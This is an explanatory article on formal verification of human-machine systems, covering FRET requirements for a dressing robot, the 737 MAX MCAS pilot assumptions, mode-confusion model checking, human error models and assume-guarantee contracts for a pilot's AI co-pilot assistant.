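A hazard analysis usually produces ordinary sentences, which software cannot check. With NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET), an engineer rewrites a sentence in FRETISH, a restricted form of English, and the tool translates it into temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. A FRETISH requirement must name a component, include the word "shall" and state a response. It can also state the operating mode, a condition, a probability and a time limit.

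Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, used the tool on requirements for a robot that helps people dress. Their starting point was 146 requirements derived from earlier hazard analyses, which used methods other than STPA. One says that the robot shall perform any necessary corrective action "in a timely manner". In FRETISH, this became:

Upon corrective_action_required Robot shall within 30 seconds satisfy corrective_action_applied

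If c means that corrective action is required and a means that the robot has applied it, the formula FRET generates is

G((¬c ∧ X c) → X F[0,30] a) ∧ (c → F[0,30] a)

G means "at every step", X means "at the next step", and F[0,30] a means that a becomes true within 30 seconds. The first half of the formula requires a to become true within 30 seconds whenever c changes from false to true. The second half covers the case where c is true from the start.

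A specialist with experience of dressing experiments in the laboratory supplied the 30-second figure, which FRET could not. The specialist also helped turn "a high level of accuracy" in detecting collisions into a probability of at least 0.9. The formula depends just as much on what its variables represent. If *c* records the robot's own detection of a problem, a robot that never detects one meets the requirement. Because *a* records only that the robot did something, the robot can also meet the requirement with an action that doesn't help.

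Rewriting the sentences exposed other ambiguities. One requirement, for a user who obstructs the robot's path, listed position tracking, an alert at a boundary "and/or" an emergency stop. The researchers split it into three. In other cases, different hazards led to the same formal requirement. The 146 original requirements became 117 distinct ones, 82 of which specified either an immediate response or the order of two events. The work took ten weeks and included about ten hours of discussion with the specialist.

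FRET can also check whether any system could meet a set of requirements together. In the dressing study, one requirement was for the robot to confirm an ambiguous or risky command immediately. Another was for it to use more than one input channel before confirming an incomplete spoken command. When both conditions hold, the robot may have to confirm before it has used the second channel. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed a correction but do not report whether it resolved every conflict. Some of their checks timed out, and others failed because the requirements did not specify the robot's initial state in enough detail.

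### What a requirement can say about a person

"Operator shall respond within 20 seconds" would be valid FRETISH, but the requirement cannot ensure that an operator responds in time. The response time is an assumption, which an assume-guarantee contract can record alongside the requirement that the machine raise the alert early enough.

Leveson and Thomas derive information requirements from responsibilities. For example, if a flight crew has to switch off an automatic brake controller when it malfunctions, the crew needs to know about the malfunction, so the controller must report its faults. A program can check that the report appears on the crew's display within a stated time.

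Authority to override is also checkable. A requirement can state that the software shall release control within half a second of a manual command and shall not take it back without consent. Overriding the software is only useful if the person can then do something. Neogi and colleagues give the example of an aircraft with eight rotors whose flight control system fails catastrophically, where it is unclear what a pilot could do to recover it. They advise against counting on the pilot to deal with a fault if there is too little time, the pilot cannot maintain awareness of the situation, or the necessary skills have faded.

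Understanding is harder to specify. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes an imaginary AI adviser that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. The paper identifies two ways the advice could fail when a controller reads it. The sequence may keep changing, or the controller may be unable to understand it in time. Engineers could limit the first problem by capping the number of changes per minute. For the second, they could limit message length or measure reading times in trials, but neither would establish that a particular controller had understood a particular recommendation. Larwood and colleagues expect repeated failures of this kind to lead some controllers to ignore the adviser and others to follow it without understanding it.

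Attention presents the same difficulty, because an eye tracker can record that an operator looked at a warning but not whether they understood it. In the dressing study, even requirements about the robot lost meaning when they were turned into formulas. One requirement was that the robot listen for the user's speech while giving audio feedback, and another was that it stop the feedback when the user spoke. Both became the same formula, which covers stopping but not listening.

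Good judgment is probably the hardest to formalise, because it matters most in situations that nobody has described. Neogi and colleagues cite a review of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55% of these incidents, and over 45% of those cases had no checklist or procedure for the malfunction. A requirement that pilots follow the checklist would not describe what they did in the cases where none existed.

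### The 737 MAX and the assumed pilot

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a safety analysis relies on an untested assumption about people. The aircraft's new engines tended to push its nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. A high reading from a single angle sensor could trigger MCAS. If the pilots countered the movement with their trim switches and the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. False readings triggered the software on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

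*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes how Boeing assessed the hazard of MCAS activating when it should not. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the resulting movement, counter it immediately with the normal controls, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. It therefore classified the hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The classification set the safety requirements for the systems that supported MCAS, so an assumption about pilots helped determine how reliable the equipment had to be.

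When Boeing tested pilots in a simulator, its engineers made the stabiliser move as MCAS would, but they did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause the movement. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt heavier forces on the control column and noticed the nose drop. On the real flights, the bad sensor also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Neither the tests nor the written analysis covered the effect of all these signals together.

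The NTSB compares three crews who faced MCAS activations. On the flight before the Lion Air accident, in the same aircraft, the crew eventually switched off the electric trim. The captain switched it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off again, and they finished the flight with manual trim. The accident crew countered more than 20 automatic trim movements in six minutes, but did not fully counter the last few. The Ethiopian crew appear to have switched off the electric trim, but the aircraft was still badly out of trim. The flight data suggest that the electric trim was back on about half a minute before impact, and MCAS then acted again.

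According to ThePrint, pilots were assumed to recognise a failure within one second and react within three more. The crew on the earlier Lion Air flight took three minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem and stop MCAS. They survived, so recovery was possible, but the safety analysis depended on crews responding promptly and in the expected way.

Indonesian investigators said Boeing's assumptions were consistent with industry guidelines but "turned out to be incorrect", according to The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019). The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that might accompany a failure, and that the US aviation regulator develop methods for validating assumptions about pilots' responses. A joint study by the regulator and industry had already found in 2002 that there was no method for estimating how likely human error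 was with a particular design. Neogi and colleagues reported in 2025 that a standards committee was drafting guidance, but that industry still had no well-established document on how to validate such assumptions.

Under STPA, an unwanted nose-down command from MCAS would have remained something to prevent, because Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to keep an unsafe command on the list even if pilots might recover from it. But analysts would not have learned from STPA how long pilots take to respond. Engineers can only learn that by testing pilots under realistic conditions.

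### Hazards missing from the model

Formal verification would not have corrected the assumption either. If an engineer had modelled the stabiliser, MCAS and a pilot who always responds correctly within four seconds, a model checker might have proved that the aircraft always recovers, and the proof would have been valid for that model. Adding the stick shaker to the model would not have changed the result unless the simulated pilot could also respond late or choose the wrong procedure.

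Neogi and colleagues report that Cody Fleming's group at Iowa State University identified this as a general gap in model-based safety analysis. If the model omits a dangerous scenario, its results cannot support a claim of safety. The group's method, STPA+, looks for such omissions before verification begins. It addresses three causes: wrongly defined safety constraints, poorly constrained process models and inadequately designed controllers. All three could occur with the approved route. The constraint might cover only draft routes, the fleet controller's process model might have no state for "approved but no longer safe", and the controller might have no rule for that state.

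Even a better search can't guarantee a complete list of hazards. In *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, Kopeikin applied STPA-Teaming to a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and found causal factors that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This is good evidence for the extension, but another method might find more. Neogi and colleagues conclude that no design process will identify every hazard in a complex system operating in an open environment. They propose using new aircraft first for work such as wildfire fighting and hurricane relief, where the public benefit may justify some unknown risk, and collecting data that could reveal problems before they cause an accident.

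## How can a person be represented in a model that a computer can check?

Engineers can represent a person who can respond late or make mistakes by modeling what the person believes about the machine, the steps of their task, the mental processes behind those steps, or the chance that each step goes wrong.

*Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* (Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, 2013) also surveys checks of models that don't include a person. In one, researchers modelled the display of an infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a vein. The top line was supposed to show one of three messages exactly when the drug was flowing. The researchers found that pressing a function key could replace the message while the drug was still flowing. A nurse might then think the pump had stopped, but the model doesn't represent the nurse or what the nurse believes.

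### Mental models and mode confusion

Mode confusion arises when a machine is in a different mode from the one its operator thinks it is in. In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) describes both the machine and the operator's mental model of it as state machines, runs them side by side and searches for a point where they differ.

The example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulators. One captain had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet and entered that altitude, which armed altitude capture, a setting that should make the autopilot stop the climb there. Soon after 4,000 feet, the autopilot switched to a mode for levelling off smoothly and disarmed capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the vertical speed, which put the autopilot back into a climbing mode with nothing armed to stop the climb.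 The captain noticed at 5,000 feet and said, "Oops, it didn't arm." The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet, in airspace that might have been assigned to another aircraft.

Rushby's model leaves out altitude and speed. Two variables describe the autopilot: its pitch mode, which has four possible values, and whether capture is armed. A third records whether the pilot expects the aircraft to stop at the chosen altitude. This expectation changes only when the pilot presses the capture button or the aircraft arrives. Otherwise, the pilot can press any button at any time. The property to check is

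pilot expects a stop = (capture is armed OR the autopilot is levelling off)

The search took about a quarter of a second and found this counterexample:

| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed? | Pilot expects a stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No |
| Pilot presses the capture button | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the chosen altitude | Levelling off | No | Yes |
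| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | Yes |

In the third row, the pilot's expectation is still correct, because the autopilot is levelling off. In the last row it is wrong, as it was in the simulator.

Leveson and Palmer had already found this problem by examining a specification by hand, and had suggested keeping capture armed until the aircraft reaches its altitude. When Rushby added their repair to the model, the search found that pressing the "altitude hold" button now disarmed capture, while the pilot expected it to stay armed. Rushby removed that effect and found another mismatch. If the pilot pressed the capture button a second time during levelling off, they believed that capture was cancelled, but the aircraft levelled off anyway. Rushby then changed the model so that the capture button had no effect during levelling off. The next search covered all seven reachable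 states and found no mismatch.

Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding a rule that could reverse the pilot's expectation at any moment. The searches then found many mismatches. Rushby next added a light that shows when capture is armed, and assumed that the pilot reads it before every action. With the light, the pilot's expectation was correct after each of the pilot's own actions. However, this result depends on the pilot never failing to check the light, an assumption that takes the place of the earlier one that the pilot has a perfect memory.

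Researchers can't observe a pilot's mental model directly, so they have derived models from training materials and questionnaires. Bolton and colleagues cite Donald Norman's observation that people's real mental models are incomplete, unstable and hard for them to "run". Rushby argues that a plausible model is enough, because the aim is to find error-prone designs. This is a good reason to take counterexamples seriously, since a design that contradicts the training manual needs attention even if some pilots understand the system correctly. The argument gives less support to a search that finds no counterexamples, because that result rules out surprises only for pilots who hold the modelled belief. Denis Javaux tried to make the beliefs more realistic by letting rarely used knowledge fade from the model, and found that this could produce mode confusion in rare conditions.

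Rushby adds that the approach does not cover cases where people struggle to recall the right mental model or have too much to attend to. Rushby also does not know whether the specification matches the real autopilot, since the specification was meant to demonstrate the method.

### Task models and generated errors

A task model describes what a person does to reach a goal. Bolton and colleagues developed a notation for task models called the Enhanced Operator Function Model (EOFM). It breaks a goal into activities, then smaller activities, and finally single actions such as pressing a button. Conditions specify when an activity can start, when it repeats and when it is complete. Other symbols show whether the parts must happen in order, can happen in any order, or are alternatives. A translation program turns the task model into a state machine that a model checker can combine with a model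 of the equipment.

Even a person who follows the task correctly can get into danger. In one of the survey's examples, a driver switches on cruise control, then accelerates to get ahead of a merging car and stays at the higher speed. When a traffic light turns red, the driver takes their foot off the accelerator. The car slows only to the cruising speed and goes through the light. Each step fits the task model, and the problem appears only when the task is combined with the car's behavior.

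*A Formal Method for Assessing the Impact of Task-based Erroneous Human Behavior* (Bolton, Molinaro and Houser, 2019) also models mistakes by letting the simulated person break the rules of the task. At any moment, each activity or action is ready, executing or done. An omission moves an activity to "done" before the person has completed it. An intrusion starts one at the wrong time, a restart begins it again without reason, and a delay leaves it in its current state. The person can also enter a wrong value or remember one incorrectly. If an operator's task is to read a route and then approve it, an omission in the first step makes the simulated operator approve the route without reading it, even if the analyst did not think of that mistake beforehand.

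Without a limit, the simulated person could do almost anything, so the analyst sets a maximum number of errors. The published cases show how the searches grow:

| System | Errors allowed | States searched | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation therapy machine | One | 702,048 | 2.7 seconds | Unsafe treatment possible |
| The same machine, repaired | One | 685,632 | 2.7 seconds | No unsafe treatment |
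| Pain medication pump, repaired | One | 1,198,592,964 | Just under 3 hours | No wrong prescription delivered |
| Apache helicopter, 56 searches | At one point in the task per search | 3,261,110,619 in total | Just over 34 hours | 39 errors that could lead to friendly fire |

The fault in the radiation machine occurs when an operator selects the wrong mode, corrects it too quickly for the machine to keep up, and gives the treatment. In *Generating phenotypical erroneous human behavior to evaluate human-automation interaction using model checking*, Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu (2012) used an earlier method of generating errors to find a problem in this machine. The repaired machine checks its power level before it allows treatment.

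In the helicopter model, a pilot who followed the procedure never fired on a friendly target. In one dangerous error, the pilot remembered the wrong location and used it to request permission to fire, which matches real Apache incidents. The other kinds of failure were plausible but did not appear in accident reports, and the researchers had no helicopter to test them on.

As Bolton and colleagues allowed more errors, the number of states grew roughly linearly, whereas it had grown exponentially with an older method. Even so, each additional error added about 30 million states in a test task with only four actions.

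The method can only distort actions that are in the task model. For example, the modeled person can't insert the wrong bank card unless the analyst has included the step of choosing a card. The results also don't explain why a person would make an error, because the task model doesn't represent attention or memory.

### Cognitive architectures

A cognitive architecture is a program that simulates the mental processes common to different tasks. In ACT-R, separate modules handle vision, memory, goals and hand movements. About every 50 milliseconds, a central system selects a rule that fits the current situation, such as "if the car ahead is closer than I want, slow down". The rule changes what the simulated person is thinking or doing. Simulated people can differ in their settings for memory decay, learning speed and random variation.

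Soar uses rules too, and engineers have also used it to build a cockpit assistant for unreliable sensors. According to Wang and Pinto, both architectures treat thinking as a search through a problem space. The search starts in an initial state and applies operators to move to other states until it reaches the goal.

These processes can produce mistakes that nobody programmed into the model. In an ACT-R study of pilots taxiing at an airport, navigation errors arose from interactions between the simulated pilot, the co-pilot, the controller and the airport. An analyst can therefore look for the cause of an error, such as a memory that faded before the pilot needed it.

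The detail that makes these models informative also makes them hard to check, so engineers usually simulate them instead. Vincent Langenfeld and colleagues translated parts of ACT-R into timed automata, which are state machines with clocks, so that a model checker could find defects in an ACT-R model. But complete translations are too large for current programs that construct control strategies, and they omit the probabilities with which ACT-R selects its rules. Wang and Pinto describe general cognitive models as difficult to build, brittle and unsuitable for systematic verification.

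Using simulation and model checking together can reduce the difficulty. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, combined the two to look for automation surprises early in design. Wang and Pinto describe a similar method for air traffic control. A model checker searches variations on one simulated scenario, and any counterexample it finds is then sent back to the simulator for closer study.

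Another option is a much simpler architecture. Paul Curzon and colleagues modelled a cash machine user with a main goal, getting cash, and secondary goals such as getting the card back. The simulated user can leave once the main goal is complete. The researchers used a theorem prover, which helps people construct mathematical proofs, and found that the user could take the cash and forget the card, which psychologists call a post-completion error. They then changed the machine to return the card before it gives out the cash, and proved that the new design no longer allowed this error.

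### Putting probabilities on errors

That proof doesn't show how often people forgot the card with the old design, or what other errors they still make with the new one. In *A formal method for including the probability of erroneous human task behavior*, Bolton, Zheng and Kang (2021) examined both cash machines with a model that assigns a probability to each error in the task.

They took the probabilities from CREAM, a method for predicting human error that distinguishes observation, interpretation, planning and execution. An analyst rates nine working conditions, such as the available time and the quality of the procedures. Let S be the number of conditions that improve performance minus the number that worsen it. The probability of an error is then

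P = 10^(C + aS² + bS + c)

C comes from the usual error rate for that mental function, and a, b and c are values that other researchers fitted to data on human performance. Putting their values into the formula gives these results:

| Kind of error | S = 4 | S = 0 | S = −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution, such as pressing the wrong button | 0.09% | 1.0% | 17.5% |
| Interpretation, such as misjudging whether a step is complete | 1.3% | 7.5% | 57% |

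The ratings are subjective, and they have a large effect. Bolton and colleagues used S = 4 because most people know cash machines well.

The researchers first tried to calculate the probabilities exactly, but the computer ran out of its 128 gigabytes of memory after more than 24 hours. They then used statistical model checking, which estimates a probability from random runs of the model, and 25,000 runs took 37 seconds. When the machine gave out the cash first, users left the card behind in 4.5% of runs, and left the card, the cash or both in 7.3%. When the machine was redesigned to return the card first, users forgot the card much less often, but they still left something behind in 6.4% of runs.

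The 4.5% is close to the 5% that psychologists have observed in other tasks whose design encourages post-completion errors. The match is encouraging, but it is a single comparison and depends on the choice of S. With a neutral rating of 0, each interpretation error would have been more than five times as likely. Bolton and colleagues think the predictions seem high for such a familiar task, but they argue that ranking designs correctly matters more than getting the exact percentages right. That is reasonable for choosing between two cash machines, but checking a safety target such as one failure in a million requires an accurate absolute figure. Random sampling is also inefficient for such rare failures, since 25,000 runs would probably not include one.

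The model also assumes that S stays the same throughout a task and that an earlier error does not make a later one more likely. All randomness in the model comes from the person, so the machine and the surroundings always behave predictably. The Naval Research Laboratory's overload model avoids some of these assumptions by estimating the risk from the operator's eye movements in real time, but it predicts only one kind of harm.

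### Learning a driver and playing against it

Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, try to keep some of the psychology of a cognitive architecture in a model small enough to check. HCPS are human-centred cyber-physical systems, in which people and software jointly control something physical. They use ACT-R to simulate a driver, learn a small automaton from the simulated driver's behaviour, and compute when the car should intervene. They want to find out what information the automation needs about the person and what actions it must be able to take. For example, if it can detect an inattentive driver early, a slight alert may be enough to prevent a collision, but it needs to be able to brake if the driver does not respond.

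In the case study, the simulated driver follows another car on a single-lane road. The driver chooses an acceleration based on the time headway, which is the gap to the car ahead divided by the driver's speed. The researchers adapted the driver model from one that other researchers had validated.

They learn the automaton with L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* treats the driver as a black box that it can restart. It feeds in sequences of headways, each at one of four levels, and records the driver's responses in a table. Each row is a sequence the driver has seen, and each column is a possible continuation. If two rows have the same responses in every column, L* treats them as the same state. In the published table, the driver responds to level 1 with an acceleration of 0 after seeing level 1, but with −3 after seeing level 2. The two sequences must therefore lead to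 different states, even though the current headway is the same.

When the table is complete and consistent, L* builds an automaton from it. There is no exact way to check that the automaton matches an ACT-R driver model, so the researchers compare the two on many random sequences. They add any difference to the table and repeat the process until the tests find no more. The final automaton had 13 states and 52 transitions, one for each combination of state and headway level. It is an approximation, because ACT-R can produce behaviour that no finite automaton can reproduce, and the random tests may have missed some differences.

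The next step is to model driving as a timed game. One player is the automation, which can warn the driver or brake. The other player controls everything else, including the driver, the car ahead and errors in the sensors. Each player chooses an action and a delay, and the player with the shorter delay acts first. A winning strategy for the automation keeps the car safe whatever the other player does within the rules. The program UPPAAL computes such a strategy by finding the states from which the automation can still avoid a collision.

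UPPAAL found a strategy with three modes. If the headway and the predicted time to collision are large enough, the automation accepts the driver's acceleration. If either falls below a warning level, it gives a hint that prompts the driver to look again. If either falls below a critical level, it brakes. In one simulated moment, the driver wanted an acceleration of 2 with almost no headway, and the automation imposed −1 instead.

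UPPAAL checked only that the following car does not reach or pass the position of the car ahead before the destination. The strategy would satisfy this property even if the gap were a few centimetres or the car never arrived. The researchers also wanted as few interventions as possible, but the final formula does not include that goal. Their table of simulated moments does not entirely match the strategy. In two rows where the automation should leave the driver in control, the driver chose −2 and 0 but the car applied +1. A lag between the two columns might explain this.

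The driver model is also a rather weak opponent because L* produced a deterministic automaton, which always responds the same way to the same sequence of headways. The strategy has to cope with sensor errors, but not with another driver who reacts differently to the same situation. Hajnorouzi and colleagues suggest using L* or a similar method to learn automata that allow several responses or include probabilities, which would make the game harder to win and the result more useful.

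Because the small automaton may omit something important, the framework includes a test of the strategy against the full ACT-R driver. If the strategy fails this test, L* uses the failed runs to learn a better automaton, and UPPAAL computes a new strategy. This loop is not guaranteed to converge. Engineers can stop it when performance reaches a chosen level or when the results stop changing much, but neither criterion proves that the automaton is adequate. The researchers had not yet applied the loop in the case study. If UPPAAL finds no winning strategy, engineers can refine the driver model or give the automation more actions, such as stronger braking.

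Two further problems would arise in a real car. L* learned only the order of events, so the researchers added the timing by hand. The strategy also assumes that the automation has access to the full state of the game, including the driver's, but a real car can only infer the driver's state from signs such as gaze direction, which are often weak. Hajnorouzi and colleagues therefore say that experiments with real people are still necessary.

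### When the proof covers only the modelled person

A proof about any of these systems applies only to people who behave as the model allows. For example, the proofs do not cover a driver who falls asleep, in the case of the 13-state automaton, or a pilot who never looks at the light, in the case of Rushby's last model.

The most direct way to model a person is to let them do anything. The proof about the approval button that locks during a mismatch takes this approach, since it holds no matter when or how often the operator presses the button. Such a proof doesn't require studying operators, so engineers should probably prefer it whenever the software can block every harmful action.

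Many decision systems exist because a person can judge things the software can't, but guaranteeing safety whatever the operator does can mean leaving that person less to decide. If the Apache pilot can fire at any time in the model, the property "never fire on a friendly target" fails immediately, and the designers learn nothing from the counterexample. They could restore the property by having the software block the weapon over friendly territory. But the software would then take over part of the pilot's decision, and it would need to know where friendly territory is.

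Allowing more errors in the model is a compromise that extends a proof from one error to two or three while the person keeps their role. It takes more computing time, and the pain pump model already had 1.2 billion states with a single error. It also produces more counterexamples for someone to judge. The helicopter searches found 39 dangerous errors, but each search allowed mistakes at only one point in the task, so none covered a pilot who makes one mistake while entering a location and another while requesting permission to fire. Analysts can use probabilities to decide which errors to examine first, but those probabilities depend on ratings such as S.

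The third reply is to compare the model with real people. Bolton and colleagues' survey describes researchers who let people operate a running version of the formal model and checked whether their actions matched the task model. Hajnorouzi and colleagues suggest continuing the comparison during use by having the automation monitor for actions that its model of the driver did not predict. This treats the human model as the assumption in an assume-guarantee contract and gives a warning when the assumption fails, though the warning may come too late for the automation to respond.

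Data on rare behaviour are also hard to collect. Suppose a proof assumes that operators miss a particular warning at most once in 1,000 times. To support that with 95% confidence, testers would need about 3,000 independent trials with no misses. The trials would have to resemble real work, including fatigue and competing alarms, and the result would apply only to similar operators and equipment. A small design change, such as to the timing of an alert, could make the data obsolete.

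## What did a formal check of a pilot and an AI assistant find?

Engineers on a NASA-funded project wrote a pilot's expected behaviour into an assume-guarantee contract and proved safety properties that depended on it. They later examined what happens when the pilot does not follow the contract. Collins Aerospace led the project, called Assured Human Machine Interface for Increasingly Autonomous Systems (AHMIIAS), with the Florida Institute of Technology and Soar Technology. According to Neogi and colleagues, it ran from February 2021 to March 2023 and concerned short passenger flights between rural areas and a city centre.

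The project's software assistant acts as a co-pilot on a simulated AW609, a tilt-rotor aircraft that can take off vertically. It compares position readings from GPS, lidar (which measures distances with laser light) and an inertial measurement unit (which tracks the aircraft's own motion). *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021) describes two scenarios. In the first, tall buildings disturb the GPS signal. The assistant detects that GPS disagrees with the other two sensors and alerts the pilot, who accepts or rejects the diagnosis. In the second, the pilot sees a damaged vehicle on the landing pad and aborts the landing, and the assistant proposes another landing site.

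The researchers took their requirements from airlines' crew resource management, whereas Leveson and Thomas would have started from possible losses. Two practices from crew resource management shaped the design. A crew member who passes on information waits for an acknowledgement, and the pilot in command listens to the others but makes the final decision.

### Contracts for the assistant and the pilot

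The researchers described the parts of the system and their connections in the Architecture Analysis and Design Language (AADL), a standard notation for embedded systems. The pilot is one component of this model, along with the assistant, the three position sensors and a sensor that detects weight on the wheels. They then gave the components contracts and checked them with Loonwerks' Assume-Guarantee REasoning Environment (AGREE). AGREE tries to prove properties of a whole system from its components' contracts, without analyzing their internal workings. This keeps the search manageable, but the result holds only if every component satisfies its contract.

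In words, three of the rules are:

- **Pilot's answer:** The pilot answers "agree" or "disagree" about a sensor exactly when the assistant reported that sensor as unreliable one step earlier.
- **Reliability:** The assistant counts a sensor as reliable if its position is close enough to that of at least one other sensor. The permitted distance depends on the aircraft's height above the ground.
- **Switching:** The active sensor, which is the one in use, stays the same unless the pilot agrees that it is unreliable and another reliable sensor is available.

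Because the pilot's contract uses the word "exactly", the modelled pilot never comments on a sensor without an alert, so the model does not cover a pilot who notices the GPS drifting before the assistant does. Bhattacharyya and colleagues treat the contract as an expectation to test in a simulator with a human operator, or to enforce through the interface where possible. For example, the display could grey out the "abort landing" option when the aircraft is not landing.

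AGREE proved nine properties of the pilot and assistant together. Three of them rule out GPS, lidar or the IMU being the only reliable sensor. These three follow from the definition of reliability, since if GPS is close to lidar, lidar is also close to GPS. But under that definition, two sensors that drifted together would both count as reliable and make a correct third one look faulty.

Another property, which matters more for what came later, allows an unreliable sensor to be active only if the pilot disagreed with the assistant's assessment, the sensor has only just become unreliable, or no reliable sensor was available one step earlier.

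The reasoning can be followed by hand. Suppose GPS is active and unreliable, it was already unreliable one step earlier, and lidar was available as a reliable replacement. The argument depends on the pilot's contract, which requires the pilot to either agree or disagree now. If the pilot had agreed, the assistant would have switched to lidar. GPS is still active, so the pilot must have disagreed, which the property permits.

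### From the contracts to the program

AGREE's proof doesn't show that the assistant's program meets its contract. The researchers had written the program as a set of rules in the cognitive architecture Soar, so they built a translator that turns Soar rules into a model for nuXmv, a model checker. For instance, one Soar rule proposes the takeoff action if the aircraft is in its takeoff phase and in vertical flight mode, with a throttle setting below 0.9. In nuXmv, these conditions become one case in a list that determines the next action. Like Soar, the model repeatedly selects and applies a rule, but it reduces Soar's priorities to two levels.

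The researchers ran 24 queries on the unreliable-sensor scenario and 26 on the aborted landing. They also gave nuXmv a simple description of the aircraft, based on the flight simulator X-Plane, that included how the throttle affects altitude. Without it, nuXmv found counterexamples in which the altitude stayed at zero at full throttle, or in which faulty sensors recovered before the assistant had diagnosed them. Excluding the zero-altitude runs makes sense. The early sensor recovery seems physically possible, because a GPS signal could return when the aircraft passes a building, so an assistant for real flights would need to handle it.

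Formal checks and simulation together exposed nine errors. Five were in the design of the assistant, two in the translation, one in the assistant's requirements and one in the pilot's. These are some of them:

| Location | Error |
|---|---|
| Assistant | It had no rule for the pilot's "agree" or "disagree", because another program was handling the answer |
| Assistant | Its throttle rules covered values above and below 0.9 but not 0.9 itself, and the throttle could exceed its maximum |
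| Assistant | It did not check that a replacement sensor was reliable before suggesting it |
| Assistant's requirements | A mistake with parentheses affected which sensor it should recommend |
| Pilot's requirements | The pilot chose a landing site one step too late |
| Translation | Some variables that hold real numbers became integers |

Most of these are ordinary programming mistakes, and careful testing might have found several. The translation errors are more worrying because they can affect the checker's results. One wrongly declared variable caused nuXmv to prove properties that should have failed. Engineers can guard against this by including properties they know to be false and confirming that the checker rejects them.

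The researchers had designed the Soar program in parallel with the AADL model, and the two did not match. The switching contract in the AADL model refers to the sensor that the assistant recommends, if there is one, but the Soar program did not represent a recommended sensor, so nuXmv could not check the contract as written. The researchers instead checked a similar property, that the assistant does not change sensors until one is faulty and the pilot agrees. A program could satisfy that property and still switch to another faulty sensor.

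The two sets of proofs therefore do not form a single proof from the pilot's contract down to the program. Bhattacharyya and colleagues recommend building future assistants from the architecture model and keeping the two consistent as either changes.

### When the pilot does not answer

In 2021, the researchers left the question of an unresponsive pilot for later work. Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, using AMASE (Architectural Modeling and Analysis for Safety Engineering), which adds faults to an AGREE model. Engineers usually use such tools to study equipment failures, but here the fault is a pilot who doesn't respond to an alert.

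Two requirements then fail. One of them simply states that the pilot responds, so it fails by definition. The other is the rule about when an unreliable sensor may be active. AMASE produced this counterexample, in which sensor 1 is GPS and sensor 2 is lidar if the numbering follows the 2021 model:

| | Step 0 | Step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Active sensor | 1 | 1 |
| Assistant's assessment of sensor 1 | Unreliable | Unreliable |
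| Was sensor 1 reliable one step earlier? | Yes | No |
| Sensor recommended one step earlier | 1 | 2 |
| Was a reliable sensor available one step earlier? | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot's answer | None | None |
| Requirement on unreliable sensors | Holds | Broken |

At step 0, sensor 1 has just become unreliable, so the requirement allows it to remain active. The assistant raises an alert and recommends sensor 2. At step 1, the pilot should answer but doesn't. The assistant may switch only if the pilot agrees, so it keeps using sensor 1. None of the three cases in which an unreliable sensor may remain active now applies, because the pilot has not disagreed, the fault is no longer new, and sensor 2 was available.

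The assistant meets its contract throughout. The counterexample arises because the switching contract treats silence the same as "disagree", while under the requirement a faulty sensor may be kept only if the pilot actually answers "disagree". This difference did not affect the result when the model assumed that the pilot always answers. Ganeriwala and colleagues treat the counterexample as a potential vulnerability in the design.

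The two-step counterexample is evidence of a gap in the rules for who decides, but engineers would need other evidence to judge how dangerous the gap is. The requirement breaks as soon as one answer is missing, so the same counterexample covers a pilot who would have answered a moment later and one who has collapsed. It gives no probability for either. The position error in this run is also moderate. The model divides errors into a normal range, levels 1 and 2, and a safety range for the most serious ones, and here the error rises only from level 1 to level 2.

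They could close it in several ways. They could rewrite the requirement to count silence as a refusal, which would leave the faulty sensor in use. They could have the assistant repeat the alert more insistently, which helps only if the pilot can respond. Or they could let the assistant switch by itself.

### Switching after five seconds

If the pilot does not respond within five seconds, the extended assistant itself switches from the unreliable sensor to a reliable one. According to Ganeriwala and colleagues, it does this when the error is "within a safety threshold". They use almost the same words for the errors that always trigger an alert, so the phrase probably refers to the safety range.

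Under this rule, the assistant no longer waits for the pilot's consent but acts unless the pilot objects within five seconds. Ganeriwala and colleagues still describe the pilot as having the final authority, but a pilot who is busy with something else for that long does not make the decision.

They tested the agent in X-Plane, including trials in which it switched sensors without any input from a pilot. Their paper reports no formal check of the five-second rule. The proofs from 2021 cannot stand in for one, because the rule contradicts the switching contract, under which the active sensor changes only with the pilot's agreement. Engineers would have to rewrite the contract and run the analysis again. A new version might read:

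*The active sensor stays the same unless another reliable sensor is available and either the pilot agrees to switch, or the error is in the safety range and the pilot has not answered for five seconds.*

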